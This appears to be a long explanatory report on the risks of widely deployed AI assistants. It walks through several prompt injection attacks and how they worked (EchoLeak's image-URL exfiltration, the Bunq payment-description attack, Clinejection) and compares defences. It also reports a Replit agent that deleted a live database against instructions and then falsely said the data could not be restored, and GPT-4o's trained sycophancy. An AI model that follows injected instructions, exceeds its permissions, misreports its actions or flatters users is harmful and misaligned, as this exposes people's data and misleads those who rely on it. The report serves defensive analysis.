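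Untrusted text can also reach an assistant through payment descriptions and web forms. In a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, Vissers and Van hamme sent a customer €0.02 and wrote instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's app (*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, 2026). The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that attackers could inject instructions into Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce through public web forms. Microsoft and Salesforce have issued patches.

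The employee's permissions make this worse, because they usually cover far more than the task needs. The project manager may be able to open rival suppliers' bids and a salary spreadsheet that somebody forgot to restrict. The window supplier can't open these files, but instructions in its email might get the assistant to open them.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Willison (2025) calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For example, an attacker has nowhere to put instructions if the assistant never reads outside text, and can't receive the data if the assistant has no way to send it out.

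The last of these is easy to overlook, because even a link or picture in an answer can carry data out. The trifecta also covers only data theft. In the Bunq attack, the harm came from what the customer read, so the attack didn't need to send anything out of the bank.

### EchoLeak and what followed it

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, the instructions could make Copilot leak sensitive details from any emails and files the employee could read.

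Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past several defences. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email was worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed one way of writing them. The attack used that gap to put the stolen data into the address of an image, which the employee's app tried to load automatically. The app accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch a page from anywhere.

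The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists exploitation as "none". Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a working product, but "weaponized" is a strong word because only researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

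That one repair protected every customer, but for about four months beforehand, they were exposed to a flaw they didn't know about and couldn't have patched themselves.

Researchers have kept finding similar vulnerabilities in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one, fixed in July 2024, that required the victim to click a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, June 2026) describes another one-click attack, which could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes.

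On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that needed no click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks could send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real-world use of them.

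*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, which the same team found. Their employer, Cato Networks, sells AI security products and so has an incentive to be pessimistic. But their criticism is reasonable, because this was the fourth such disclosure about one product in under three years.

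### An attack that reached users

In February 2026, an unknown attacker exploited a prompt injection flaw in the release process of Cline, a coding tool. Cline's developers kept their code on GitHub, where anyone could file a problem report, and used an AI bot to sort the reports. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recounts that the researcher Adnan Khan made the flaw public on 9 February and that the attacker used it eight days later.

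The attacker put instructions in the title of a report, and the bot followed them. The attacker combined this with weaknesses in how Cline stored files and credentials to obtain the token Cline's developers used to publish new versions. The token worked much like the stolen API keys described earlier, except that it gave access to Cline's users instead of a model.

The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports around 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be smaller, since one machine can download a package more than once. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says that the only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, and that "no malicious code was delivered". But the attacker could have installed a password stealer in the same way, and OpenClaw itself has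 full access to the computer it runs on.

A bot that sorts problem reports does not need a route to the release process. Cline could have prevented this attack by removing that route, without making the model any better at spotting injected instructions.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent with broad permissions can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no further changes without his approval. The agent wiped his live database anyway, deleting records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

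Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was only text in the model's input. It made a deletion less likely, but the agent still had working credentials for the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised changes that didn't depend on the model following instructions. Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

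Larger companies have had accidents too. Last Week in AI reports that Meta confirmed an internal agent had exposed company code and user data for two hours in March 2026 to engineers who weren't authorised to see them. Neither accident involved malicious text, so a filter for such text would not have prevented them.

### How often injections succeed

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions, though the published results depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed every time in a restricted coding environment but often worked when the model operated a computer through its screen. Digital Applied (2026) gives coding results for Fable 5 from June. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a general test by the security company Gray Swan.

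| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% (Opus 4.8: 2.09%) |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) |

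The coding figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 come from different tests, so they don't show that Fable 5 is easier to attack. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable and mostly show improvement. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark.

Even a very low rate may not protect a company that attackers target repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that an injected email works one time in a thousand, and an attacker sends one to each of a company's 1,000 employees:

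1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 3,000 employees the chance is about 95%. One success may be all the attacker needs, because many employees can open the same files.

Repeated attacks aren't fully independent, which helps the defender somewhat. In a Gray Swan test in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some set-ups probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly, and a patient attacker will look for the weak ones.

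An attacker can also practise without the target noticing. A hosted model is the same for every customer, so anyone can buy a subscription and refine an email until it works on their own account, though they will not know the target company's files or settings. Testing on the target itself is riskier because a series of odd emails may alert its security team.

Prompt injection attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, but a true success rate of about 2% would still produce no successes in 129 independent trials roughly one time in thirteen, and the test covered only the attacks that Anthropic tried. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon,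 which it says no other known benchmark has broken. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What each defence guarantees

Some defences make a successful injection less likely, while others limit what it can do.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
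|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Nothing in any single case; attacks succeed less often | Little once trained; the model may ignore some legitimate instructions |
| Filters | Nothing in any single case; they catch many recognisable attacks | Computing and false alarms |
| Least privilege | The assistant can't read or change what its account can't reach | Setting up permissions; the assistant can do less |
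| Human confirmation | Listed actions wait for approval | Time and attention |
| Isolation | Code stays inside a sealed environment, if the seal holds | Fewer useful connections |
| Separating planning from reading, as in CaMeL | Untrusted text can't choose the actions | More computing, rules to write and some failed tasks |

Training and filters are the easiest defenses to add because users hardly notice them, but their quality varies a lot. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. These are percentages of individual attacks, so the attacker could have succeeded at least once in a larger share of environments.

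Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access that its task requires. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, even when the model has been completely fooled. It also makes the assistant less useful, because people buy these assistants to search everything. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside email in some situations. With that setting on, the project manager's assistant might never find the supplier's message about the windows.

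Asking a person to confirm each important action would probably have saved Lemkin's database. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot only displayed an answer containing an image, which people don't normally think of as an action to approve. People who get dozens of approval requests a day may also start approving them without reading them.

Isolation fails when data can still get out of the isolated environment. Microsoft's documentation said that the environment where Copilot ran code blocked outgoing traffic, but one of the ReLeak attacks still got data out. Developers can also leave a route open deliberately. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it put secrets in a plausible message.

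### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, assumes that some injections will always fool the model. It divides the work between two models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a strong defence and describes the two models as a planner that never sees what the tools return and a quarantined model that reads untrusted material but makes no decisions.

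In the building example, the planner would see only the project manager's request. It would write a short program to find the supplier's latest email, extract the delivery date, work out the new completion date and send it to the client. The quarantined model would read the email and return a date. If the email also contained a request for the price list, the list would not be sent, because the program has no step for attaching it and the quarantined model can't add one.

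Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks the action against the company's rules, which might forbid sending a confidential file to an outside address or using an address that came from an outsider's email. The models can't override these checks. CaMeL doesn't need access to a model's weights, so a company can build it around a model it reaches through an API.

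Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system with no defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Many companies might accept the lower completion rate and higher token use for payments or legal files but not for everyday questions.

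The benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Strict rules interrupt legitimate work, but loosening them can let data through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises having the planner write its programs in a restricted form of Python, because some features of Python make it hard to check, before a program runs, where its data could end up. The paper proposes a stricter language.

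CaMeL works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads. If the project manager asks the assistant to handle whatever the client's email requests, the planner can't write the program without knowing what the email says. But letting the email shape the plan would bring back the risk of prompt injection.

CaMeL also does not ensure that the information is true. If a supplier lies about the delivery date, the assistant can still send the client the wrong date, even though the lie adds no step to the program. An assistant that summarises bank payments could still repeat a scammer's message from a payment description, because the plan called for showing the customer a summary.

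## Assistants used by hundreds of millions of people

Most people who use ChatGPT ask it about things like a rash, a tax form or a failing marriage, without connecting it to a company database. The main danger for them is a bad answer. If an assistant gave a dangerous answer to one user in 100,000 each week, a company with 1,000 employees would probably never notice. At the same rate, 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would get a dangerous answer each week.

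### From a small rate to a number of people

The expected number of people harmed is the product of three numbers:

expected cases = users × share exposed × chance of harm per exposed user

A user is exposed if they are in a situation where a bad answer could hurt them. For suicide, OpenAI published an estimate of that share in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy (2025) put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million:

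800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would also count people repeatedly, since someone in a long crisis may appear every week. If the suicide share is still 0.15%, it now represents about 1.8 million people a week, but OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

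Such rare conversations are hard to count. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the other users, it would add 400,000 people to the total, a third of the published figure. Missed cases would lower the total.

Even a perfect count of users in distress wouldn't show how many ChatGPT had harmed. Many would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have got help from it. The result depends heavily on the third number in the formula, the chance of harm, which OpenAI's post doesn't estimate. ChatGPT would seriously harm 1,200 of these users a week if the chance were one in 1,000, but only about one if it were one in a million.

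OpenAI's test results can't fill this gap. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a reliable number of failures a week. An answer can also fall short of the guidelines without hurting anyone.

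An average can also hide much higher risks for some users. OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that safeguards could break down in long conversations and its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours are probably more likely than most to be lonely or unwell. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

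### Evidence of harm and benefit

Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the world population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the assistant had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the difference would be about 720 deaths. Nobody could detect a change that small from the total, or tell from a list of individual cases whether the overall effect was good or bad.

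Controlled trials can do better, but are far too small to measure deaths. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial couldn't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

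There is some controlled evidence that a chatbot built specifically for therapy can help. Researchers at Dartmouth tested their own chatbot, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen considerably more among its users than among people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and people who use ChatGPT on their own don't have that supervision.

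### The lawsuits

Court cases document a few conversations in detail but can't show how common they are. In November 2025 seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven victims had died by suicide.

In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

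One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias died six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. If the family's account is right, those improvements didn't prevent a serious failure in this case, though such failures could still have become much rarer overall.

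The families' lawsuits depend heavily on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. The families reply that OpenAI made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, that count as defects. The question was still open at the start of December, and families who win that argument would still have to prove that a defect caused the harm.

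Other cases involve violence against third parties. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge rejected an argument about a parallel case in state court, so the ruling doesn't establish that ChatGPT was to blame.

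People who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Families of seven other victims had sued in April, alleging that the company failed to notify the police about the alleged shooter. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

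OpenAI couldn't reasonably call the police after every automatic flag, because most flags for something this rare are false alarms. That excuse is much weaker once staff have read a user's conversations and have specific reasons for concern.

State governments are now suing OpenAI too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people using ChatGPT and make them dependent on it.

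### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and unintentionally made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. ChatGPT's score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

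In a hypothetical example, somebody asks an assistant about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer's score | Flattering answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The honest answer gets the higher score as long as user approval makes up less than about 29% of the total. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even without any instruction to flatter and with the main signal still favouring honesty.

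A thumbs-up is a useful signal for many questions, such as how to write a spreadsheet formula, because the user can usually tell whether the answer works. It is much less useful for advice, which users rate within seconds but may not be able to judge for a year. How often people return has the same weakness as a measure, since people return both to things that help them and to things they find hard to stop using.

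Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial and the training both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to win approval would tend to do well in the trial.

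Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of including no one who was harmed. Releasing the update to 500 million people, the number of weekly users OpenAI reported at the time, would harm about 5,000.

Some of the expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had explicitly told them to look for. OpenAI chose to rely on the encouraging numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

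The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and finished it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

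That is fast by most industries' standards. But anyone who asked for advice that weekend may have received worse advice than they would have the week before, with no way of knowing it. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when a model's metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. These changes address the failure OpenAI described, but the company still judges for itself whether its most popular product is too agreeable, even though a more agreeable one may attract more use.

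OpenAI's rollback of the April update to GPT-4o didn't resolve the complaint in the November lawsuits. The plaintiffs say that GPT-4o was sycophantic from the start, and the rollback removed only the increase in flattery, restoring any flattery that was already in the earlier version. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while" before April.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

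An assistant's mistakes can also matter more because many organisations use it to make decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, where competing employers or lenders all rely on one algorithm. Besides the familiar risk that a shared system could fail everywhere at once after an unexpected shock, they showed that monoculture can also make decisions worse without a shock, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

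In a simplified example, two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding applicant, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's staff would pick her 60% of the time. A hiring algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and second 10%. The two firms' staffs make mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm.

| How the firms choose | Each firm's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them hires her |
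|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 42% | 84% |
| One uses the algorithm | 49% with the algorithm, 39% without | 88% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whether the other firm goes without it (49% versus 42%) or uses it (40% versus 39%). So both adopt it, and both end up worse off, at 40%, than when neither had it, at 42%. The algorithm is more accurate, but if it ranks the best applicant near the bottom, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake instead of assessing her independently.

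*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at the same problem from the applicant's side. It calls it "outcome homogenization" when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with.

Suppose Maria, whose CV has a three-year gap because she was caring for her father, applies to ten firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the ten firms judged applicants independently, a typical applicant's chance of rejection everywhere would be:

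0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6%

If all ten firms use the same model with the same instructions, the chance that they all reject an applicant is 75%, because they all make the same decision. Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenisation by dividing the actual rate of rejection by every firm by the rate expected if the firms decided independently, which is about 13 here. If the model marks Maria down for the gap, she could apply to a hundred such firms and still get no interviews.

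Human recruiters share prejudices too, but some are more biased than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met prejudice at one company had a reasonable chance of avoiding it at the next.

In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but building systems on the same foundation model didn't always have that effect. Training only a small add-on layer led to more uniform failures than retraining the whole model. Companies now often adapt a model just by writing a system prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. This may carry over even more of the original model's mistakes, but the experiments used much older models and didn't test prompting.

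### Different models, similar mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, so buying from different providers protects firms less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

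In a second set of 349 models, average agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer errors, but they will have a larger share of those errors in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, suggests that the problem persists. It found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority answer would be right more than 99% of the time. The fifteen models tested scored 84.3% by voting, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of them answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting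 couldn't reveal which one was right.

So a person who checks ChatGPT's answer with a second chatbot gets less reassurance than two independent opinions would give. The same applies to companies that use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated the less accurate models, partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

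They also tested hiring directly, using real CVs and 20 models. If 20 firms made independent decisions and each interviewed the top quarter, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor fits whom any sensible recruiter would have turned down, so not all of the gap is unfair exclusion.

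Uniform decisions can also help some applicants. When Kim and colleagues simulated a full job market in which each firm had one vacancy, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose among several offers, and the firms they turned down made offers to others. Having time to apply to more firms also mattered less. With random decisions, a person who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

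In this simulation, the newest models gave employers the best results, even though their mistakes were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. An employer would therefore be right to prefer the most accurate model available. Maria still has the same problem, because the most accurate models may also be the most likely to agree about her.

### Repairing millions of conversations at once

The best reply to all these worries is that when a developer corrects an assistant, the correction reaches users as easily as a mistake would. By contrast, retraining every doctor or helpline volunteer in the world to respond better to a suicidal caller would take decades.

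In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The following month it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. If the risk of harm to users fell by a similar proportion, the update may have done more good than most public health campaigns.

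The estimates come from OpenAI and measure compliance with its own guidelines, which may not match what helps people. Clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, but they judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Like the election links described earlier, these are features of OpenAI's own app, so other companies' apps don't get them automatically.

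Someone also has to notice a problem before anyone can fix it. OpenAI could see signs of distress because people typed them into ChatGPT, and users complained about the flattery within days. The pattern in Maria's rejections is much harder to detect. She sees ten polite emails, each firm sees one ordinary decision, and the model's provider may see only ten seemingly unrelated requests to score a CV. New York City already requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one employer can't reveal that nine others turned down the same person. Someone would have to compare decisions across companies, which Kim and colleagues say researchers have hardly begun to do.

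## What happens when a shared model fails, changes or is switched off

An assistant's users share the copy on the provider's servers, so the provider can correct it for all of them at once. They can also all lose access at once if the servers fail, the provider retires the model, or a government orders it offline, and all three happened in 2026.

### Outages

Providers report availability as a percentage, which can make long interruptions look small. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a service that works 99.9% of the time can still be down for about 43 of them:

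43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43

At 99%, the same sum gives 432 minutes, or about 7 hours. That could be one quiet night or most of a working day.

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API's availability at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April 2026 and called this substandard for business services. Availability has since improved. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June and 99.46% for the 90 days to 26 August. OpenAI (2026) reported much higher figures for the previous winter.

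| Service | Period | Reported availability | Equivalent downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | About 99.05% | 6.8 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June | 99.17% | 6.0 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August | 99.46% | 3.9 hours |
| Claude's website | 90 days to 10 June | 98.82% | 8.5 hours |
| Claude's website | 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% | 4.6 hours |
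| OpenAI's APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes |

OpenAI's services were probably more reliable, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The figures cover different periods, and OpenAI warns that its own are averages across all its models, customer tiers and types of error. Averages can understate a failure that stops one product completely. If a company gave twelve components equal weight, a 12-hour failure of one would count as one hour of downtime.

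ChatGPT has had longer interruptions since then. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) records errors that affected some users of ChatGPT, its office agent and its coding agent for 4 hours and 24 minutes. For anyone who couldn't use ChatGPT throughout, the incident used up all the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in six months.

On 23 November 2026, Claude produced errors for up to 78 minutes. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) lists Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku among the affected models. A developer who planned to switch from one Claude model to another in an emergency would have had trouble with both.

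Outages matter more as people hand work to agents. Someone who sees an error message can try again later, but an agent scheduled to send invoices overnight may not run. During an incident on 13 November, Anthropic reported that scheduled tasks could start more than two hours late and that some never ran. A separate failure at Microsoft that week stopped Claude from reliably searching customers' Microsoft email and calendars for more than 24 hours, though Claude itself was mostly working.

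Keeping a second provider ready is an obvious precaution, but both AI providers may rent servers from the same cloud company or depend on the same network service, and so fail together. If two services each work 99% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or about 4 minutes a month. If a fifth of each provider's downtime comes from a supplier they share, both will be down at once about 0.2% of the time, or nearly 90 minutes a month.

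IsDown's *Outage in ChatGPT* (2025) records a ChatGPT failure of about three hours on 18 November 2025, which OpenAI traced to an outside supplier. The supplier was Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Its failure also kept people from reaching Claude.

A second provider also takes work to maintain. A system prompt that works well with one model may work poorly with another, so the deployer has to test both regularly. It also needs a contract and data terms with each provider. A large bank can manage this, but a dentist who bought a booking assistant from a small software firm probably doesn't know which model it uses or whether there is a backup.

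### Updates and retirements

A model can also stop working for a customer while the provider's servers are running normally. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its coding answers that ran without edits had fallen from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. A programmer could easily delete the marks, but an application that ran the answers automatically would have broken.

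Providers now let developers choose a dated version of a model, which shouldn't change until the provider retires it. Providers usually give notice before retiring a model, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. This gives deployers time to test the replacement, though they have to do so on the provider's schedule.

Users of chat apps have had less warning. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users were furious; some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and others compared losing it to losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI said that paying subscribers could use GPT-4o again, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the sudden removal a mistake.

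OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for retiring GPT-4o. Old models take up computers that could run newer ones, and GPT-4o was at the centre of the November 2025 lawsuits over suicides and delusions. But the people most upset by its removal may have included those most emotionally dependent on it, and an abrupt change could itself harm them. A longer notice period would have helped them prepare, but it would also have kept them talking to the model for longer.

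### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

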